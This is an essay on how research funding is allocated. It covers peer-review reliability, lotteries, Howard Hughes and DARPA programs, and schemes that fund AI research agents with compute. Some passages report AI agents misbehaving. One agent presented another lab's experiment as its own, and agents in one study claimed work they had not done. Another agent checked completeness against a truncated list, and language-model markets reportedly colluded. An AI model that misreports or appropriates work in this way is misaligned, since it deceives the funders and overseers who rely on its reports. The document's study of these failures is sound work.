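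Choosing different reviewers would not have reduced disagreement much for the Norwegian funders. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Hand-picked experts disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, which Hesselberg and colleagues had not expected. Two specialists may see different real problems in the same proposal, so this extra disagreement need not be a fault.

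Discussion brings the members of a panel into agreement with one another, but perhaps not with other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides on the experiment with the 25 applications, reports agreement of 0.08 between individual reviewers before they met. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was slightly below zero between panels. These figures come from the same narrow range of good applications, so they exaggerate the disagreement. Still, when a panel is unanimous, a funder should not assume that another panel would have reached the same verdict.

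Suppose a funder has 500 proposals and money for 100, its reviews have a reliability of 0.5, and quality and reviewer errors both follow bell curves. It will fund about 57 of the 100 best proposals, compared with about 20 if it chose at random. This is the favorable case, in which reviewers look for the right qualities and make only random errors.

### Whether panels mark down novelty

Reviewers may also share a preference that the funder does not, and averaging more reviewers' scores will not remove it. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues set up a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

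The second finding is stronger because evaluators were assigned at random. Near and far evaluators scored the same proposals, so differences in quality can't explain why the near ones were harsher. Random assignment can't rule out that explanation for the novelty finding, because a proposal's novelty is the same whoever reads it. Novel proposals might have been weaker in other ways, and low scores alone don't prove that the evaluators were wrong.

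Averaging scores could lead a panel to reject a novel proposal even if none of its reviewers dislike novelty. Suppose the microbiologist proposes an unorthodox way to kill persisters, and three reviewers give it 1, 5 and 6, where 1 is best. A safer proposal gets 3 from everyone. The safer one wins with an average of 3 against 4, although only the unorthodox one had a reviewer who thought it outstanding. A funder that wants a few great successes and can tolerate failures might prefer the proposal that divided the panel.

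One remedy is a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer approve a proposal for funding over the others' objections. IFP, a US think tank that works on science policy, has suggested that the NIH give golden tickets to randomly chosen study sections and compare the projects they fund with those funded by the other sections. Another is to let an official overrule the reviewers' scores.

### Partial lotteries

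If reviewers can barely distinguish a proposal at the 8th percentile from one at the 12th, the funder could choose between them by lot. In a partial lottery, a panel first removes the weak proposals. It may fund a few outstanding ones outright, and the rest enter a random draw. Fang and Casadevall argued for this system at the NIH in *Research Funding* (2016), on the grounds that scores among the top fifth of proposals predict productivity barely better than chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

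The slope in Fang and colleagues' data gives a rough estimate of how many citations a lottery would lose. Suppose the NIH has money for half of the proposals in the top fifth. If it draws lots among all of them instead of funding the better half, the winners' average percentile gets worse by about five points, and each grant yields about 48 fewer citations. If it draws lots only between the 8th and 12th percentiles, it loses about ten citations for each grant in that band. So I think the case for a narrow lottery around the payline is much stronger than the case for one across the whole top fifth.

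In return, reviewers can stop arguing over tiny differences in score, and an unorthodox proposal that gets into the draw has the same chance as a safe one. The funder can also evaluate its grants by comparing the later work of the draw's winners and losers. Because only chance separates the two groups, the comparison gives a fair estimate of the grant's effect without the assumptions that regression discontinuity needs.

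A lottery saves applicants little time, because they still have to write the proposals. IFP cites an estimate that researchers spend up to 44% of their time on grant writing and reporting. It recommends asking for short concept notes first, then full proposals only from applicants who pass.

Trials have become more common. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 to study how funding works. According to IFP, the unit has already produced evidence on partial randomization, the consistency of peer review, and having applicants review one another's proposals. IFP gives no results from these trials, and it judges that researchers know more about what is wrong with American science funding than about how to fix it.

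### Research agents that apply for compute

In *A Society of Researchers* (October 2026), Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone of Transformer Lab describe a system that funds AI research agents much as the NIH funds scientists. They argue that nobody can plan the work of thousands of agents, because nobody knows which questions will prove productive. Like Polanyi, they want those doing the research to choose their own projects. But the agents share one pool of compute, so something has to decide which projects run.

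A funding round has four steps:

1. A call goes out to some or all of the "labs", with a brief, a budget and a time horizon. The system reserves the budget from the pool.
2. Every "principal investigator" in those labs, a long-lived agent with its own research approach and appetite for risk, writes either a proposal or a reasoned refusal. The refusals tell whoever wrote the call what the agents found wrong with it.
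3. Three AI judges score each proposal separately. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the last whether the bet is bold enough to be worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals get compute. Each successful investigator then directs a group of around a hundred agents, and unspent compute goes back to the pool.

A human, whom Asaria and colleagues call the mayor, decides what the calls contain, which labs receive them, how the judges work, and how much compute the whole system has, but never tells an investigator what to study. Asaria and colleagues regard total compute as the natural point of human control, because agents that learned to improve their own institutions could rewrite the calls and the judges' instructions, which are only text, but could not give themselves more compute.

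They have run part of this design on their own infrastructure.

| Part of the design | What they ran | What they have only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and proposals | Several calls, about 150 proposals | Fees, limits per lab or a first sift, to hold down the number |
| Judges | Three judges scored all the proposals | Checking scores against later reviews of the work |
| Grants | A few tens of projects | A comparison with other ways of organizing agents, using equal compute |
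| Reputation | A record of each investigator's projects | A lottery near the funding line, so that early winners don't keep winning |

The mayor began with one broad aim, to improve how language models learn from text before any later training. The labs settled on a technique that builds a large model out of a smaller trained one. An early paper found a small gain but left open whether to count the compute used to train the small model. A different lab then proposed to redo the comparison with that compute included. It reported that the technique reached the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other labs also tested the claim, and they don't all agree. No outside reviewer has checked the papers.

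Asaria and colleagues suggest that a central planner would have had to guess beforehand that the accounting was the problem, while their system funded the lab that pointed it out. That is plausible, but they have not run a planner on the same problem. The mayor also read the labs' papers and wrote each new call in response, so the calls became narrower as the work went on. An NIH program officer does something similar when they spot a gap and write a targeted call. Some of the credit may belong to the human who wrote the calls, and a fair comparison would give the planner an equally attentive human.

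One incident shows a weakness that a human funder would recognize. The rules kept the labs' identities separate, but all the labs used the same computers. An agent listed the jobs running on them, found another lab's experiment, and presented it as its own earlier work, complete with results.

### Markets and shared goals

Two other papers from 2026 propose different ways to organize research by AI agents. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and their Google DeepMind colleagues (2026) expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to fall toward zero while the cost of testing it in the physical world stays high. AI can now predict millions of crystal structures, for example, but somebody still has to make the materials. They want AI agents and human scientists to trade for scarce resources such as laboratory access, with prices and contracts settling much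 of what review panels decide now. Agents would then have to judge whether a test is worth its cost, so better ways of ranking ideas before an expensive test would be very valuable.

Asaria and colleagues distrust bidding, citing experiments in which markets of language models rewarded speed over quality and encouraged collusion. They conclude that bids must be reviewed before they are funded. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of collusion, but neither group has compared a market with a review panel.

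Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes changing what funders decide. A grant panel normally judges the importance of a problem, the quality of an approach and the ability of the applicant together, partly because capable researchers are scarce. Törnberg thinks AI agents make it possible to separate these judgments. People would set the goals and assign resources to them, and agents would choose the methods and earn rewards for progress that others have independently confirmed. A funder would then need to make fewer predictions about proposals, but it would need a trustworthy way to confirm progress, and Törnberg warns that agents may pursue whatever is easiest to measure. He runs a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, which puts some of his principles into practice, though he reports no results from it. He recommends giving matched groups of agents different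 rules and comparing what they produce, which is much easier than experimenting with the structure of a human funding agency such as the NIH.

### AI in the reviewer's seat

All of these schemes need somebody to judge a great deal of work, and human reviewers are slow. One test of AI in that role used 959 real proposals to an Indian national funding program. A committee had already screened them for their fit to a call and passed 323 on to expert review. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compares the committee's decisions with those of two automatic screens, one using keyword lists that people had written for this call and the other using a language model.

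| | Keyword rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, of the 323 the committee chose | 255 (79%) | 148 (46%) |
| Wrongly rejected | 68 | 175 |
| Passed, of the 636 the committee rejected | 115 | 96 |
| Agreement with the committee overall | 81% | 72% |

The language model would have rejected more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted to keep. Rejecting a good proposal is the more serious mistake at this stage, because later reviewers will never see it, whereas they can still reject a weak one that passes the screen. The overall agreement rate doesn't show this problem, since a screen that rejected every proposal would have agreed with the committee 66% of the time.

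I would not conclude from this that language models screen badly in general. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model, and they tested only one version of the screen, which was strict by design because they added rules rejecting any proposal that contained certain phrases. A looser instruction would probably have saved more good proposals but left the experts with more to read. The task was also to judge whether a proposal fitted the call, which is much easier to put into keywords than scientific quality. The study does show that a funder should count wrongly rejected proposals before it lets any automatic screen reject applicants without human review.

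The schemes for research agents raise a further problem, because the same model may write a proposal and review it. Törnberg argues that agreement between agents that share a model may provide little independent evidence, though he does not measure this. The earlier example can show how large the effect might be. If three reviewers each have a reliability of 0.25 and their errors are independent, quality accounts for half of the variation in their average score. If the reviewers are instead three copies of one model whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, quality accounts for only 28%, compared with 25% for a single reviewer. A thousand copies would raise this only to 29%. Yet the copies' scores would correlate at 0.85, so a funder who checked only whether reviewers agree would think them highly reliable.

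The problem gets worse if the author is a copy of the same AI as the reviewers. The author has already picked the idea it rates highest, so a reviewer with the same blind spots will tend to like it for the same mistaken reasons.

Review by the same model can still add something if the reviewer has information the author lacked, such as the competing proposals or a record of earlier failures. Finding an error in a finished calculation is also often easier than avoiding it. Asaria and colleagues give each judge a different question for a similar reason, but they regard three such judges as a bare minimum and liken a uniform panel to one drawn from a single school of thought. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and would record their scores before they see one another's. This may help less than it seems, since models from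 different companies also tend to produce similar ideas. A funder could measure how much it helps by planting proposals with known flaws and counting how many each kind of panel catches.

### When running the experiment is cheap

A proposal is a prediction about an experiment, so reviewing one makes little sense if the experiment costs less than the review. Suppose a funder wants the best 20 of 100 ideas. Writing and reviewing each proposal costs *r*, and running each experiment costs *c* and reveals how good the idea was. If the funder runs everything, it pays 100*c* for 20 good ideas, or 5*c* each. If it reviews first and runs the top 20, it pays 100*r* + 20*c*. If the reviews have a reliability of 0.5, the funder finds about 11.4 of the 20 good ideas, at a cost of 8.8*r* + 1.75*c* each. Reviewing first is cheaper per good idea only when running an experiment costs more than about 2.7 times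 as much as writing and reviewing a proposal.

The agents in Anthropic's August study were probably below that line in many cases, because each method they tried took at most about thirty minutes of training on one processor. A written application to a panel would have been mostly a waste of time for them. Reviewing proposals makes sense in Asaria and colleagues' system, where a grant pays for the work of about a hundred agents. It makes even more sense for the microbiologist, who may need months of work with infected mice to test one idea. Between these extremes, a funder can pay for a small pilot or a simulation first. Tomašev and colleagues recommend simulations as filters, but warn that agents are good at finding solutions that work only in the simulation.

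Writing a proposal has some benefits regardless of its cost. A person can read it and stop a dangerous experiment before it starts. It also records what the researcher expected, which makes it harder to reinterpret a failure later. One lab in Asaria and colleagues' system put a numerical prediction in its proposal, and then had to report in its paper that the measurement disagreed.

But because agents write proposals quickly, one agent can submit ten, which a scientist who needs weeks to write each application won't do. One small call in the system drew nearly a hundred proposals. If an agent submits ten reworded versions of the same average idea, and reviewers err independently on each, the highest-scoring version will typically land in about the top seventh of all proposals. A panel that ranks by score would then reward whoever submits most often. Asaria and colleagues are considering an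 application fee, a limit per lab and a quick sift before full review. The limit per lab is the simplest, but it only works if agents can't evade it by submitting a reworded idea through another lab.

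## Long commitments and tolerance of failure

After a panel picks the microbiologist's proposal, the charity must still decide how long to fund her and what to do if the work fails. If it renews her grant only after good results, she has a reason to choose experiments that will probably succeed. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out what kind of contract would lead a researcher in her position to try riskier ones.

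### Paying for late success

Manso's model has two periods, and the researcher either succeeds or fails in each. In each period she can idle, use an established method with a known chance of success, or try a new one whose chance is uncertain and at first looks lower. Manso defines exploring as trying the new method first, keeping it if it succeeds, and returning to the established one if it fails.

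An invented example shows why exploring can be worthwhile. Suppose the established way of screening drugs against persisters gives a useful result in half of all two-year periods. A new method has a 35% chance of working every time and a 65% chance of never working. The established method is the better choice for the next two years alone, but trying the new one for that period shows whether it works, which helps the microbiologist choose a method for the second period. Using the established method twice yields one success on average. Trying the new method first yields an average of 0.35 successes in the first period and 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675 in the second, or 1.025 in total.

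In general, exploring is worthwhile if

e ≥ p − p(s − p) / (1 + s − p)

Here *p* is the established method's chance of success, *e* is the new method's chance at the start, and *s* is the new method's chance after it has succeeded once. In the example, the right-hand side is one-third, so the new method is worth trying if *e* is above that, even though the established method succeeds 50% of the time. The advantage grows with the number of periods because the researcher can use what she learned for longer. Over ten periods, the established method yields an average of 5 successes and exploring yields about 6.4.

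Whether the microbiologist explores depends on which successes the charity rewards. The table shows how many rewarded successes she can expect under three contracts.

| Contract | Established method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal only after a success, every success rewarded | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Both periods guaranteed, every success rewarded | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Both periods guaranteed, only a second-period success rewarded | 0.50 | 0.675 |

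Under the first contract, she keeps to the established method, and nobody learns whether the new one is sound. Guaranteeing both periods gives exploration a slight advantage, which disappears if the new method takes a little more effort. Rewarding only late success makes the advantage much larger. It also discourages idling, because a researcher who does nothing in the first period has only a 0.5 chance of success in the second.

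In Manso's model, the funder sees results but not what the researcher did, so it has to infer whether the researcher explored from the pattern of successes and failures. The best contract pays nothing for an early success, because the established method produces more of those than exploration does. It pays more to a researcher who fails and then succeeds than to one who succeeds and then fails.

The funder may do best to pay a bonus for an early failure if that is better evidence than two successes in a row that the researcher tried the new method. In the example, two successes are the better evidence, and so cheaper to reward, because they are 1.4 times as likely with the new method as with the established one, while an early failure is 1.3 times as likely. An early failure would be the better evidence if the established method succeeded 60% of the time and the new one 45%.

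These contracts work only if the researcher believes the charity will honor them. After a failed first period, the charity may find it cheaper to stop paying, and a microbiologist who expects that will choose safe projects from the start. Manso gives the example of Bank of America, which used 25 branches to test new services and told the team in charge to aim for a failure rate of 30%. In the first year only 10% of the tests failed. The team's leader explained that they would have lost the bank's acceptance if too many tests had failed.

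The threat of losing the grant also deters idling, so whether it helps or hurts a funder depends on whether their main worry is a lazy researcher or a cautious one. The model allows only two outcomes, success and failure. If a new method could produce a spectacular result early on, rewarding that result would also encourage exploration.

Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory, where people ran a simulated business. One group received a fixed wage, another a share of all profits, and a third a share of the profits from the second half only. The third group explored more and was more likely to discover a novel strategy. But a laboratory session is very different from a scientific career, so the result may not apply to scientists.

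### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. He later wrote that without strong results when the grant came up for renewal, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly. The work succeeded, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

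In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked whether scientists take more risks when failure has milder consequences. They studied the 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 and who didn't leave the program voluntarily. Most had five-year terms. At renewal, each submitted only five papers and a short plan. Those the institute turned down received two more years of declining support, which gave them time to find other money before they had to close their laboratories.

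The institute was lenient at the first review in practice as well as in its stated policy. It ended 15.5% of appointments at that review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second. Azoulay and colleagues found that a scientist's output during the term helped predict the second decision but not the first.

The institute kept no ranked list of runners-up, so regression discontinuity was impossible. Azoulay and colleagues instead used 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Those prizes were small, so the winners still depended on outside grants, mostly from the NIH. To make the two groups comparable, they estimated each scientist's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from career age, gender, type of laboratory, NIH funding and earlier highly cited papers. They then gave each prize winner a weight:

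w = p / (1 − p)

Here *p* is the estimated chance of appointment. A prize winner with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance gets a weight of one-ninth. The comparison therefore relies mostly on prize winners who resembled the appointed scientists. Four Howard Hughes scientists had records unlike any prize winner's, and 45 prize winners had almost no chance of appointment. Removing both groups left 69 Howard Hughes scientists and 348 prize winners.

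Azoulay and colleagues compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, both with these weights and without them. They prefer the weighted estimate.

| Effect of appointment on the number of | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +39% | +19% |
| Papers in the most cited 25% | +31% | +24% |
| Papers in the most cited 5% | +55% | +34% |
| Papers in the most cited 1% | +97% | +44% |

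The effect is largest for the most cited papers, as one would expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks. The two groups published at similar rates for about three years after the appointments, so a funder that judged the scientists at that point would have seen no benefit. The Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years.

Azoulay and colleagues put special weight on failures, because merely picking the best scientists should not have led to more of them. They counted a paper as a flop if it ranked below everything the scientist had published before the appointment date. The Howard Hughes scientists had between 31% and 41% more flops, depending on the method. But they also published more papers of every kind. In the weighted comparisons, they had 31–37% more flops and about 25% more papers in total, so any one paper was only slightly more likely to flop. The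 extra flops are therefore weaker evidence of risk-taking than they first appear.

The Howard Hughes scientists seem to have explored new topics slightly more than the prize winners did. About 8.5% of the keywords on their later papers had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners. Their keywords were also slightly newer to science. The estimated difference is 0.027, which is given as years on the blog Nintil. That would be negligible. If the figure is a proportion, like the study's other estimates, the difference is about seven months, since the keywords were on average 23 years old.

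### Whether the long terms caused the difference

Nintil's main objection is that the institute may have chosen scientists who were about to do better work anyway. The committee looked closely at each finalist's plans, and the statistical model of its choices explained only 16% of the variation in who was appointed. Before appointment, the Howard Hughes scientists already averaged 8.5 papers in the most cited 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting can select the prize winners with the best records, but some of those may have been lucky, which Nintil compares to fund managers beating the market for five years and then falling back to the average.

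Without weights, the estimated effect is less than half the headline figure. Azoulay and colleagues trust this estimate less because the Howard Hughes scientists had unusually good years just before appointment, which makes their later improvement look smaller. They acknowledge that the judges may have been good at spotting people about to make a breakthrough.

The scientists received generous research budgets, which could also explain their higher output. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded researchers did. The study therefore shows higher productivity only if a funder values a few exceptional papers far more than many ordinary ones.

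The prestige of the appointment seems to matter less. If it led readers to cite a scientist more, citations to papers published before the appointment should rise too. Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang found that they did, but only slightly and briefly.

Even if the whole effect is real, it may not hold if the program expands. The program takes only scientists of exceptional promise, and eminent reviewers spend a lot of time giving them detailed advice. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that a much larger program could maintain the quality of that advice. Their comparison of the institute's terms with NIH grants is also out of date. They describe NIH grants as typically lasting three years, but according to Nintil fewer than 10% of standard NIH grants are that short.

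The NIH Director's Pioneer Award also funds people rather than projects. It pays about $700,000 a year for five years, compared with roughly $1 million a year at Howard Hughes. Nintil summarizes an evaluation of 35 scientists who received the award between 2004 and 2006. Ninety-four experts rated 1,923 papers by these scientists and several comparison groups. They judged the award winners' papers far better than those of matched NIH grantees and nearly as good as those of Howard Hughes scientists. Finalists who missed the award did worse than the winners, but the finalists had slightly weaker records to begin with.

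The Pioneer Award looks worse than standard grants per dollar. Spending the same money on randomly chosen standard grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most simulated cases, more citations in total. The award also made less difference than its cost suggests, since 80% of the scientists who applied unsuccessfully did at least part of the proposed research anyway. Canada once spent about a sixth of its health research budget on seven-year grants to people rather than projects, then ended the scheme. Nintil found no analysis of whether those grants had produced better science.

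Both programs combine long terms with more money, more freedom and a very selective committee, so neither shows which of these matters. The Pioneer scientists did almost as well on terms that ended after five years, which suggests that very long terms add little, though the two groups also worked on different kinds of problems.

### An open question and six days

Much of the case for tolerating failure rests on what a scientist stands to lose, such as a laboratory, which an AI research agent does not have. The funder in Manso's model sees only results, but an agent's funder can also read a log of everything the agent ran, so it could instruct the agent to explore and check that it did. A long commitment to an agent requires little besides compute, and its value depends on whether the agent can use the time well.

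Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that human researchers had written for a leading machine-learning conference but not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has drifted from what the model was built for.

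An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received each question, along with $3,000 for model fees, graphics processors for experiments and, in the end, six days. The papers' human authors then graded the results on the conference's 1-to-6 scale, giving the personas paper a 2 and the data-drift paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments, and they wrote complete manuscripts. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they began with the most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the test failed, and moved on to a less ambitious one. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to explore for a minimum amount of time. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more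 than half of their money unspent.

An early failure should count for less when the test is weak. In the screening example, one failure proves that the new method is unsound. But if a small test missed a sound method 60% of the time, a failure would lower the chance that the method is sound only from 35% to 24%. A larger test, which the agents had the money for, may then still be worth running.

Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human graders, such as that testing six hand-designed signals could not show that no useful signal exists. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed a different experiment.

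Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But the evidence covers only two questions. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem.

### Follow-ups for national-laboratory scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers more problems and gives the agents more guidance. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own published or forthcoming papers. The 15 problems range from plasma physics to quantum computing. One is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can withstand before its results become useless. For each problem, the scientist listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, and the agents received the full list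 along with the original paper, code and data.

Nine models each attempted all 15 problems with no time limit. When an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues restarted it up to five times so it could review and improve its work. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed at least one integrity check, such as whether the reported numbers match the experimental records. The table shows the six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

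| Model | Scientist's conditions met | Integrity checks passed | Papers passing every integrity check | Papers claiming work the agent had not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.2% | 65.3% | 0 of 15 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 59.5% | 0 of 15 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.0% | 66.5% | 0 of 15 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.0% | 90.4% | 4 of 15 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.9% | 88.7% | 6 of 15 | 4 |
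| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 1 |

The score of zero makes the papers look worse than they are, because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. In 128 cases a required file or record was missing or inadequate, which may have little to do with the quality of the science. But 83 papers also missed the scientific targets. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, which is reason for some caution about the ranking too.

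Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 agent runs. In 58, the agent accepted weak evidence that its work was complete or correct. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then checked for completeness against that program's list of runs instead of the original plan. The check showed that all 41 listed runs had finished, and the agent relied on this result in later reviews. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of fixing it, much as the agents in the six-day experiment had done.

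The models that ran longest were among the weakest, and a given model did no better on the problems where it spent longer. Models may spend longer on harder problems, which could hide some benefit from the extra time, but a longer deadline alone would probably not have fixed these papers.

### Holding agents to a direction

If agents give up too early, a funder might forbid them from giving up. Du and Chung (2026) imposed such a rule in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*. They used Station, a simulated research community in which six AI agents choose their own topics, run experiments and read one another's papers. Three agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, two used Claude Opus 4.8 and one used GPT-5.5.

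Du and Chung added a Supervisor, another AI agent that cannot run experiments or publish. After a short warm-up, every researcher agent must send it a proposal that describes a direction, explains its scientific value and promises to pursue it for a fixed time. The Supervisor holds the agent to that promise and allows a change of direction only in exceptional cases, such as when essential software is unavailable. At regular intervals, each researcher agent must also consider whether a human expert would find its work important and whether it is about to give up too soon.

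Station reverses the arrangement at Howard Hughes, where the funder makes the long commitment and the scientist may drop a project at any time. In Station the agent makes the commitment, but it still chooses the direction, so the Supervisor doesn't need to know which direction is best.

Du and Chung gave the agents the research questions from three highly rated machine-learning papers but hid the findings. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered without internet access. They ran each question three times.

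| Findings rediscovered | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in game-playing AI | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Patterns in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The two comparison systems use a central controller to coordinate work, and they had the same total time for experiments. On the question about planning, they chose unsuitable measures early on, which spoiled their later experiments. On the question about language-model outputs, they mostly described the basic pattern, while Station's agents also explored its implications.

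The Supervisor explains only part of this lead. When Du and Chung ran the planning question without the Supervisor or the periodic reflections, the agents still rediscovered 57.9% of the findings, about three times as many as the best comparison system. So most of the advantage on that question came from the rest of Station, which combines several models and lets agents build on one another's work. Du and Chung did not test the Supervisor without the reflections, so its own contribution is unknown.

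The planning paper also dates from 2025, so the models may have seen it in training. That could inflate all the scores, but it can't explain the lead, because the comparison systems used the same models. Rediscovering a finding is also easier than writing a paper that experts would accept. Station's agents rarely found the deeper explanations, such as how a network suddenly discards outdated information.

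Holding an agent to its direction can also prolong work on a bad idea. In Anthropic's April experiment, agents that had committed to poor ready-made ideas kept using compute on them after bad results. Station's agents chose their own directions, which may have helped them avoid the worst ideas, but nobody has compared the two cases directly.

### Lack of skill and lack of trust

A funder may give an agent little freedom because the agent lacks the skill to use more, or because the funder does not trust it to report its work truthfully and stay within its instructions. These problems need different remedies, and better models may solve one without solving the other.

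The six-day experiment is mostly about the agents' skill. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the data went against them. They failed because they misjudged which ideas deserved more work. The Station study is also about skill, since it measures what the agents found and how long they persisted.

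*Into the Unknown* is relevant to both trust and skill. An agent that reports experiments it never ran gives the funder reason to distrust it, whatever the cause. The faulty completeness check suggests that at least some of these claims were mistakes, which better skill would prevent, but a funder who reads only the paper can't tell whether a false claim was a mistake or a deception.

Kirgis and colleagues saw no serious misconduct by Claude Opus 4.8, while Lee and colleagues found that it claimed work it had not done in nine of 15 papers. But the first group looked for deliberate misrepresentation in a few runs, and the second counted any false claim across 15 problems.

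The lack of skill may not last long. Claude Opus 4.8 was a leading model when the six-day experiment began in mid-2026. By October, Lee and colleagues had tested Claude Opus 5.5, which met 80% of the scientists' conditions, up from 60%. The share of papers that meet every condition can also rise suddenly. If a paper has to meet 20 independent conditions and an agent meets each one 84% of the time, about 3% of its papers will meet them all. At 95% the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Real conditions are not independent, but a score of zero in October is still weak evidence of how agents will do the following year. Station suggests that a better working arrangement can also improve results without a new model.

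More capable agents aren't automatically more trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 met more of the scientists' conditions than Opus 4.8, but it passed fewer integrity checks and claimed work it had not done in more of its papers. The newest models do better on both counts, though GPT-6 Astra still made such a false claim in one paper. As agents improve, their remaining false claims may become harder to spot because the rest of the paper will look more convincing.

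A funder that doubts only an agent's skill can try longer runs on a few problems and extend them if the results improve. A funder that doubts the agent's reports has to check them against the logs and rerun some of the experiments, but it can do so without shortening the commitment. In Manso's model, a researcher who explores needs prompt feedback but no punishment for an early failure, and Howard Hughes scientists got detailed criticism along with a lenient first review. A funder could likewise let an agent pursue one direction for weeks, inspect its records every day, and stop it for a false record but not for a disappointing result.

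## Program managers with broad discretion

A funder that reads an agent's records every day and decides whether the work should continue is doing part of a program manager's job. The best-known version of that job comes from DARPA, which the US government founded as the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. By 2018, DARPA was spending about $3 billion a year through roughly 100 managers, and the government had copied the model for intelligence, homeland security and energy. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model works at DARPA and at ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version. ARPA-E is smaller and has funded research only since 2009, but most of the measurements come from there because it let researchers examine its internal records.

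### How a program runs

ARPA-E hires scientists and engineers as program managers from universities, companies and other parts of government, usually for three to five years. The normal civil service rules don't apply, so it can hire quickly and pay well. Because nobody can make a career there, a manager gains little from a record of safe choices.

Program managers start by looking for a problem. They talk to researchers and companies, hold workshops, and look for what the agencies call "white space", an area where progress would matter and few others are paying for it. They then pitch a program to the agency's leaders, often with a numerical target. For example, a 2010 ARPA-E program on storing electricity for the grid was open only to ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Designing a program can take up to 18 months of a manager's 36-month term, so most managers create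 only one. A program might give ten teams $3 million each.

A DARPA manager can then choose teams without outside reviewers, and may assemble a team himself. Robert Taylor managed the project that built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He chose a group that included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman over the defense contractor Raytheon because he thought the group was a better cultural fit.

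Once the work starts, the teams report every quarter. The manager can change their milestones, budgets and deadlines, or end a project.

In Manso's model, the threat of losing funding after an early failure pushes researchers toward safe methods, and these managers make that threat. Azoulay and colleagues answer that the manager explores instead, by picking an uncertain field, backing several competing approaches and expecting some to fail. This protects the program from excessive caution better than it protects each team. If our microbiologist leads one of the teams, she still has a reason to propose the safest version of her approach, because she loses her funding if it fails.

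Azoulay and colleagues expect the model to suit only some research. The funder needs a mission with measurable goals, so a program to halve relapse in infected mice would qualify, but one to understand persisters would not. The technology should already exist but be young enough to improve a great deal, and something should be keeping private firms from developing it, such as the cost of building a first full-scale energy plant. They also suspect, though they had no evidence for it, that the parts of the model work best together, so a funder that lets managers pick projects but not supervise them may be disappointed.

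### Departing from the reviewers' scores

ARPA-E sends each full proposal to outside reviewers, usually two to four, who score it from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The program manager reads the reviews and the applicants' replies, then recommends projects to the agency's director, who nearly always agrees. The agency does not have to follow the scores, so Goldstein and Kearney (2024) could compare the managers' choices with those that ranking by score would have produced. Their paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015.

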